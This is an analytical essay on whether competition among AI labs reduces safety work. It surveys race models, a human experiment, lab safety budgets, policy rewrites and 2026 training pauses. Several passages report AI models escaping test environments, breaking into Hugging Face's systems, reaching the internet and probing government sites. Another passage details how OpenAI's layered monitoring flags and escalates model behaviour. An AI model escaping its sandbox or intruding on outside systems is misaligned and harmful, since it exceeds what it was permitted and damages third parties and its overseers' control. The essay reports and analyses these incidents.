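When the prize is small, safety is lowest with two competitors and improves with each additional one, but when the prize is very large, going from two competitors to four reduces safety. The effect of competition can therefore depend on how large people believe the prize is.

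In the same model, only the competitor that values victory most determines how reckless the others can be. If it loosens its restrictions, the others gain nothing by staying careful, because their caution lowers their chance of winning without preventing a catastrophe. The race story could therefore make all the labs less safe by convincing just one of them that winning mattered enough.

Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which adding firms makes AGI more dangerous. The results differ because the only downside of restrictions in the earlier model is lost competitive strength, while firms in the later model must divide limited resources between safety and speed. Labs have limited numbers of chips and researchers, so the later model probably describes them better.

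Extra teams can also reduce risk in *Racing to the Precipice* if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than corner-cutting. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Competition can also improve safety when customers want it, as business customers often do. But in most of these models, safety slows a lab down. If more safety improved a lab's chance of winning, k in the two-lab illustration would be negative and both labs would choose complete safety.

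*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets do more to prevent accidents involving a company's own product than to prevent catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. Competition could therefore lead a lab to spend more on reliability and less on research into whether future models might escape control.

### Testing the theory on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game based on a race between AI labs. Players competed in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The more often players chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum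 chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants chose unsafe development. Their general willingness to take risks made no significant difference either. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Participants' odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that competitors copy each other's recklessness.

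The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates show that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after they failed to find the effects they had predicted.

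The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the central problem in most of the models is that one lab's recklessness endangers everyone. The participants also had no shareholders, safety staff or customers. The experiment shows that people can respond more to a rival's behaviour than to the size of a risk, but it doesn't show how often lab managers do.

None of the models shows that real labs have become less safe, because none estimates its key quantities from labs' decisions. Nobody has measured how much the head of a lab would mind a rival's safe victory, or how many weeks a lab gains by cutting a given safety test. The models also leave out investors who could sell their shares and boards that could overrule a chief executive. Competitors in the models act on their beliefs about the prize and the danger, but the models don't include how those beliefs form.

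*Racing to the Precipice* implies that a lab will spend less time testing a model when a rival is about to release a similar one. Researchers could check this using release dates and testing records. To tell whether the race between the US and China matters, they would have to compare releases that faced an American rival with releases that faced a Chinese one.

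## How much is spent on AI safety?

Testing these models on real labs requires knowing what the labs spend on safety, but no frontier lab seems to publish a full safety budget. Outsiders have a week of compute data from Anthropic, an estimate from OpenAI of what monitoring costs, a count of published research and a rough guess at staff numbers. These suggest that a leading lab spends several hundred million dollars a year on safety, but they don't show whether safety's share of spending is rising or falling.

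### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research. The figure covers 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家. Anthropic called it conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the classifiers that check for misuse.

By Anthropic's count, safety made up about 12% of the research that AI systems carried out themselves. That share probably reflects the kind of work involved, since an AI agent reading transcripts or writing tests needs far fewer chips than a large training run. Research carried out by AI systems can't account for more than half of Anthropic's research compute, or safety's share of the total would be higher than 6%.

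Suppose the 6% had also held in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute. Safety research would then have used about $246 million, which is a very different share of each possible total:

| Total | Size of total | $246 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, if they took 10% of research compute | $0.4 billion | 60% |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 6% |
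| All compute | $6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| All spending | $9.7 billion | 2.5% |

The 10% in the first row is based on *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, in which Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. A lab where final runs took a similar share could truthfully say that it spends 60 cents on safety research for every dollar it spends on final runs.

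Denain and Wu also distinguish between how much a lab spends on computing and how many calculations it performs. Because of failed jobs and debugging, chips sit idle more during experiments than during a long final training run. If safety research consists mostly of small experiments, its share of a lab's calculations is probably lower than its share of computing spending.

The last row of the table leaves out the salaries of safety researchers, which may cost as much as the chips they use. If safety accounted for 5% of the estimated $2.9 billion that went to staff and other costs, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety in total, or 4% of all its spending. If safety accounted for 20%, the total was about $830 million, or 8.5%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real percentage, so these totals give only a rough idea of the scale.

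One week is weak evidence about a whole year, because safety's share of compute can change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If a lab normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety, starting a training run that adds 50 units lowers safety's share to 4%. Pausing 40 units of capability work instead raises it to 10%. A week in July could have fallen during either a large training run or a pause.

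Anthropic itself also chose the week, the definition and the method. It described its measurements as prototypes and said that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's figure is a larger percentage, but of a much smaller total. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, which a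 lab does to serve customers, during tests, and in some kinds of training.

The monitoring starts with cheap detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The cost varies a lot between workloads, presumably in part because some trigger the expensive stages more often.

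OpenAI requires this system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. To turn the 20% into a share of the lab's compute, we would need to know how much of that compute the system covers, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed:

| Share of other compute that the system covers | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
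|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI therefore has to pay for it, which makes it a real cost of safety rather than another product. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would take a sixth of its total compute rather than a fifth, because the 20% is added on top of the compute used for the work being monitored.

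Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% cover different work, so they don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Anthropic's 6% is for research and probably excludes the cost of its monitoring. In August its real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, and staff look at the 50 or so most serious. OpenAI's 20% excludes its alignment research.

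Neither figure includes the cost of delaying work to improve safety, which wouldn't appear in a safety budget. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the pause had set back all of the company's growth by two weeks, and investors want a return of 10% a year, it would have cost shareholders about $3 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. It almost certainly set back only part of that growth, but a tenth of that loss would still be about $300 million, in the same range as a year of safety research at Anthropic.

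### Counting papers and people

Published research is easier to measure than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model classified each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

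The fall at Anthropic is uncertain because it is based on only 86 posts over five years, or about 17 a year. If half of a year's posts were about safety, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points in either direction. Finke's method reduces this error by pooling neighbouring years, but the ranges for the three labs still overlap or nearly overlap. A commenter on Finke's post also noticed that the count missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. If 10 of 25 posts on the main site were about safety and the other site had 15 more safety posts, counting both sites would raise the share from 40% to 63%.

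Another commenter raised a deeper problem with the count. Labs seldom publish research that would help competitors improve their best models, but they publish safety research fairly freely, so safety's share of publications is likely to be much higher than its share of the work. The count for DeepMind also has an error in the other direction, because the lab publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models.

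A biased measure can still reveal a trend if the bias stays the same, but labs' secrecy can change from year to year. If a lab published less and less of its capability research, safety's share of its publications would rise even if nobody changed projects. This could partly explain the rise at OpenAI. Finke accepts most of these objections and says the count accurately measures something with a dubious connection to what readers want to know.

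Counting staff avoids the publication problem. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson calls investment in these roles a "rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI more powerful, and blames a "global arms race" for the companies' valuations.

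That comparison is between salaries and a total that includes chips. If 300 safety researchers cost $1 million each, their pay comes to $300 million, which is 7% of what Anthropic alone spent on research compute in 2025 and a much smaller percentage of what several labs together spent on it. But capability researchers' pay would also look small next to spending on chips. It would be fairer to compare the two groups of researchers, or the two groups' pay and compute combined.

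A headcount also depends on job titles. An engineer who protects a lab's models from theft may not count as safety staff, while someone on a safety team may spend most of the week preparing a product for release. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of safety work as AI takes over more research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Fifty safety researchers directing thousands of AI agents could do far more than fifty could in 2023.

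To see how far apart these measures can be, imagine one lab that has 2,000 researchers, publishes 40 papers a year and uses 1,000 units of research compute:

| Measure | How the lab calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research's share of research compute | 60 of 1,000 units | 6% |
| Safety researchers' share of research staff | 160 of 2,000 people | 8% |
| Monitoring overhead | 40 units to monitor 200 | 20% |
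| Safety's share of papers | 24 of 40 | 60% |

All four figures are true, and none can be calculated from the others. If this lab reported the share of papers and a rival doing exactly the same work reported the share of compute, this lab would seem ten times as careful.

### What counts as safety work?

Two labs that agreed to report the same kind of share could still get different answers, because so much of their work has more than one purpose:

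| Work | Why it might count as safety | Why it might count as product or capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | An obedient model is less likely to do something harmful | Customers pay for a model that does what they ask |
| Security | Thieves can't misuse a model they can't steal | The lab protects its trade secrets and its lead |
| Misuse filters | They can stop people from getting help with weapons | They protect the lab from lawsuits and bad publicity |
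| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | It might reveal that a model is hiding its aims | It might show developers how to fix a model's mistakes |

Training models to follow instructions has caused the most argument. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback because they wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it became a mass product. Counting the early work as safety spending would therefore reflect its purpose but miss its main commercial effect.

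Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work because of that effect, and Anthropic's 6% also excludes such work. This strict approach makes it harder for a lab to exaggerate its safety research, but it gives a minimum rather than a best estimate.

The difference could be large. Take a lab that uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them purely for safety. Suppose that another 10 units go to training that makes the model both safer and more useful, and 2 go to testing the lab's security. The lab also uses 4 units for misuse filters, outside its research compute. Depending on what it includes, its safety share is:

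| What the lab counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Pure safety research | 6% |
| The same, plus training with both benefits | 16% |
| The same, plus security tests | 18% |
| The same, plus misuse filters, with these also added to the total | 21% |

A strict definition of safety spending can discourage useful work. If researchers found a method that made models both more honest and better at their tasks, a lab that wanted to report a high share of spending on safety would get no credit for using it. A loose definition counts too much, because almost any improvement to a product makes it more reliable in some way.

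Westover and Sheffield want a definition that companies couldn't get around by relabelling their projects. They separate out narrow safety work mainly so that labs could continue it under a limit on capability research. If people couldn't agree on which projects qualify, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the category and counting the work as capability research. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is sensible for slowing AI down but would leave out much of what safety researchers do.

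### Money outside the labs

Governments have only recently begun to pay for AI safety work, and their budgets are small. Britain set up the first public institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, with an initial £100 million. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has reported funding of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. That figure may not fully reflect its access to publicly funded supercomputers.

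The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same amount its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, received for 2024. Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year average about $10 million every 75 minutes.

The race story may help CAISI. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, it told staff to assess the AI of foreign adversaries as well as American systems. Within months, CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found to be behind American ones in both performance and security. An official who cares only about beating China has a reason to fund this work, although it does little to make American models safer.

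Philanthropists support many of the researchers who work outside the labs. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants that year, most of them related to AI. These two sums and the two public budgets add up to about $175 million. The true total is certainly higher, since other foundations and governments also contribute. But even triple the $175 million would be only about 0.05% of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026.

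Adding outside funding to labs' own safety budgets can count the same money more than once. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that had £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That £5.6 million could appear in OpenAI's safety spending, in the fund's total and in the accounts of the universities that receive it.

Philanthropy also depends on how much investors will pay for AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also invested. The 5% of Anthropic's shares set aside for public benefit was worth about $88 billion after the first day of trading. If 1% of that went to AI safety each year, that would be about $880 million, five times the total of the four sums above. The money may well go to other causes.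 But a boom that reduced safety's share of spending inside the labs could make far more money available for safety outside them. A fair estimate of crowding out would have to include both effects.

Outside funding can't fully replace a lab's own spending on safety, because independent researchers often can't examine unreleased models and have far fewer chips. A university team can study how to detect deception in a model that anyone can download, but only the lab can decide to test a new model for another month before releasing it.

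### Is safety spending rising or falling?

Public spending on AI safety in Britain and the United States has risen from almost nothing before 2023 to a combined total of roughly $100 million a year, nearly all of it British. US funding for examining the AI industry has stayed about the same since 2024, while the industry has grown several times over.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring. Before August 2026, it focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run that used tools. The extra cost is unknown because OpenAI estimated the cost of the new system but not the old one.

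Anthropic probably spends more on safety research than it did last year. In the first half of 2026, it spent on compute and infrastructure at about 2.6 times the rate that Epoch AI estimates it spent on compute in 2025. If research's share of that spending stayed the same, and safety typically gets 6% of research compute in 2026, then spending on safety compute has risen unless safety's share was at least about 16% in 2025. A drop from 16% to 6% is possible, but nothing published suggests it.

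Nobody can say whether the safety share has changed at any frontier lab. That would take at least two measurements made in the same way, and Anthropic has published only one. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a safety team in 2023, but the promise doesn't show how much the team received. Finke's count has dates but measures publications, and Olson's headcount covers only one point in time.

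Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants every frontier lab to do the same, with outside auditors checking the reports. Even good audits might miss a change in the share of compute spent on safety, because that share is so small. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% if labs were trying hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of a lab's compute, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety.

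## Has the race displaced safety work in practice?

Without comparable figures for safety's share of spending at two dates, evidence that the race has displaced safety work has to come from individual decisions to weaken, delay or keep a safety measure. Labs have weakened several commitments since 2023. They and their former staff mostly cited competition with other companies, while governments have been more willing to cite a race between nations. But in 2026 OpenAI also slowed down on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim that racing displaces safety work.

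### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that it had never come close to getting 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has never published a figure that would confirm or refute this.

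The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI could have kept it in full while safety's share of compute fell sharply. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples that amount each year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. A fifth of the first year's compute is 20 units, or 0.5% of the total. Even if the team got 20 units every year, its share would be only 2%.

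Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation, since Leike blamed the focus on products, and serving ChatGPT's users required the same chips the team needed. Company politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so the team had lost its most powerful supporter after Altman returned. Neither Leike nor Sutskever publicly blamed competition with China.

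### Less time for testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. *The Washington Post* reported that the company compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days for testing, and that OpenAI was under pressure to keep up with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. *The Decoder* linked these reports to a change in OpenAI's safety policy that month, which gave automated tests a larger role.

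OpenAI said it needed less time for testing because of automation. That is partly convincing, because a computer can run tests in hours that used to take people weeks, and a model that differs little from the last one needs fewer new tests. But automated tests can't answer some questions. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much AI helps people with dangerous biology, and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Fast releases can therefore make slow tests less useful even if nobody cuts the testing budget.

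The most likely case of a Chinese lab hurrying an American one is from January 2025. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later. But on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had said that outside testing of o3-mini was complete and that the model would ship in a couple of weeks. DeepSeek may have led OpenAI to release other products sooner, but it didn't shorten the testing of o3-mini. Altman spoke of DeepSeek as a business rival rather than as a threat to the United States.

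### Permission to follow a careless rival

Some labs have written into their safety policies that they may lower their own safeguards if a competitor does without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has had one since 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the company widened it:

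| Policy | When the lab may lower its safeguards | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | (No further condition described) |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | If another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
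| OpenAI, from April 2025 | If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective |

None of these clauses requires the careless rival to be foreign. An American company could set them off as easily as a Chinese one.

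The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small if someone else was already creating it. That reasoning can go wrong when several labs use it to justify dropping a safeguard. Suppose each of five labs would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe by dropping one. Once the first lab has dropped it, each of the others can say that it adds only 2 points to an existing danger, but if all five drop it, the total risk is about 10%.

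OpenAI's conditions guard against this better, at least on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism that the revised framework made testing for disinformation voluntary.

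Such a clause shows that a lab expects its safeguards to put it at a competitive disadvantage, not that it has weakened any of them. OpenAI has promised to announce publicly if it uses its clause, which gives outsiders a way to notice.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched levels of capability with the safeguards a model would need. In the May 2025 version, the company promised to pause training if a new model was becoming too capable for its current security, and to resume only when it had put the stronger security in place.

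In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now largely in the second group.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

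The company also gave reasons that have little to do with commercial rivals. It often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to slow down. Some of the security it might need was impossible for one company to achieve alone. Governments had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", so it didn't expect a law that would bind its rivals too.

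The race between nations may have contributed through that last reason. If the race story makes a government less willing to set a common rule, each lab has more to lose by restraining itself. But this effect doesn't pass through investors.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change invites suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its best model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model could do this, the old policy required Anthropic to make a formal argument that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

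Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, and an investor might have welcomed the change, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been arguing for it for about a year. The lower threshold probably wouldn't have forced a pause either, because Anthropic already had the required security and had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

People who followed the policy closely disagree about how much was lost. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including its promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but later became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that its old clause about rivals had always made the promise to pause conditional. They also report Karnofsky's concern that the old policy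 gave staff a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could stop the company's work.

At the same time, Anthropic required itself to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports, and Anthropic has said explicitly that it remains free to pause.

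In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe. Anthropic must then match them. This resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger. But Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. The July version of the policy keeps this appendix on competitors.

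Anthropic's policy rewrite is the clearest case of a lab citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment, but it doesn't show that the company spent less on safety. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. The 2025 policy had at least estimated that adequate security would occupy 5% to 10% of employees.

### Governments change the subject

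The race between nations is more prominent in government policy. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes a shift in emphasis across several international bodies and national institutes:

| Body | Earlier | Later | Reason or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| International summits | AI Safety Summit, Britain, 2023 | AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Economic opportunity |
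| G7 group of rich democracies | Code of conduct that includes tests for biological threats, 2023 | Statement that never uses the word "safety", 2025 | Prosperity and wider use of AI |
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, 2025 | No more focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025 | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
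| NATO | Work on a standard for responsible AI, 2023 | Plan for rapid adoption of new technology, 2025 | To "win the technology adoption race" |

NATO came closest to citing the race as a reason to accept more danger. It wrote that some procedural risks had to be "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption", but it was discussing how fast armed forces should adopt technology rather than how carefully labs should develop it.

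Kraus thinks competition with China contributed to the Trump administration's policy, but gives several other causes. Many Republicans suspected that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. The administration also resented European fines on American technology companies, and other governments wanted to avoid a quarrel with it. AI companies lobbied against rules, and their case became stronger as AI proved useful and profitable.

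France's change of position on AI regulation shows why speeches about a race need careful reading. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose AI. By late 2023 it opposed binding rules for such models, together with Germany and Italy, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its founders, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. France's main worry seems to have been that European companies would fall behind American ones. Donald Trump's election came a year later, so it can't explain the change.

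Official language changed more than budgets did, since Britain and the United States kept funding their institutes. American states also kept passing AI laws. The greater loss may have been the chance to agree on a common rule, which wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

By September 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI safety again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. But Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot" and he intended to keep it that way. He openly gave the race as his reason for rejecting limits. His statement is better evidence that the race story weakens safety through politics than that it does so through investment.

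### OpenAI pauses

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence that the race has not displaced safety work. In July, some of its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, the company announced that it would slow the release of a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had held back a model of its own for this reason before.

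On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training found a way to reach the internet. The company announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. On 28 September it delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing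 tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI did all this while it was seeking investment and preparing to go public. It also acted before its competitors. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If valuation pressure always outweighed safety, OpenAI would have relaxed its requirements instead.

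However, the two pauses in training lasted only about 25 days in total and affected only part of the company's work. Astra was on the market by 11 September, so its delay can't have been more than about five weeks. Axios concluded in August that, of the two labs, "neither is stopping".

A pause was also cheaper than it would have been a year earlier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. Chips that weren't training a new model could, in principle, serve paying customers. The safety reasons may still be sincere, but the pauses don't show how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety.

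After its own models broke out of test environments, Anthropic also paused non-essential training, froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If each engineer costs $1 million a year, Anthropic reassigned $150 million a year of staff time, the opposite of what we would expect if the race were displacing safety work. Some of the reliability work would also help Anthropic sell its products.

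### Rivals begin to cooperate

In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competing companies have shared safety work for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Altman had also told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.

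Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting supply. Lehane said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first. A proposal in Congress would let labs share data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Here fear of China may help safety, because it gives politicians who care mainly about the race a reason to let American labs cooperate.

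Cooperation could reduce safety spending without reducing safety. If three labs each spend 10 units on the same test and then share one version, they save 20 units. Unless they use the savings for other safety work, the proportion of their spending that goes to safety will fall, even though each lab still has the same test.

### The boom also pays for safety

Rising valuations have made some people who worry about AI very rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that portion was worth roughly $129 billion at the end of the first day of trading. If they gave away 5% of it each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $640 million a year, comparable to rough estimates of what Anthropic spent on safety in 2025. The pledge doesn't set a schedule or reserve any of the money for safety, and a fall in the share price would shrink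 the total.

Some of the new wealth goes into politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic have also funded such groups. One of them, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending in October. Public First gave another $3 million to a group backing a long-standing advocate of AI safety in California.

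The AI boom also funded opposition to regulation. Leading the Future, a group formed to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, even though the value of their shares depended on the company's growth.

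This money counts against the claim that the race has displaced safety work only to the extent that the race story helped create it. If revenue explains most of Anthropic's valuation, it also explains most of the founders' ability to give. A safety organisation that depends on money from AI shares could also lose funding if it persuaded governments to slow the labs down.

### Why the cases can't prove the claim

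We don't know what any of these labs would have done without the race story. ChatGPT's popularity alone might explain why OpenAI left its superalignment team short of chips. Every frontier lab has heard the story, so there is no unexposed lab to compare them with. Comparing the same lab before and after 2023 doesn't isolate the story's effect either, because the lab's models, customers and investors all changed too.

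Public evidence also gives a distorted picture of how often labs cut corners. A lab will announce a pause that makes it look responsible, but it has no reason to announce that it shortened a test. Fortune (2026) reports, for instance, that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. Suppose labs shortened tests before 20 releases and extended them before 5. If labs announced all five extensions and journalists discovered two of the shortened tests, extensions would seem more than twice as common as shortened tests, when they were a quarter as common. The bias can also go the other way, since former employees with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters than those who thought testing went well.

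Accidents also make it harder to tell how the race affects safety spending. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the public and led OpenAI to pause and spend more on monitoring. If investment and safety spending both rose during 2026, that would not show that money from investors makes labs safer. More capable models could have caused both increases, by attracting investors and by causing more serious accidents that led labs to spend more on safety. Safety spending can rise after an accident and still be lower than it would have been without competition.

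### A study that could test it

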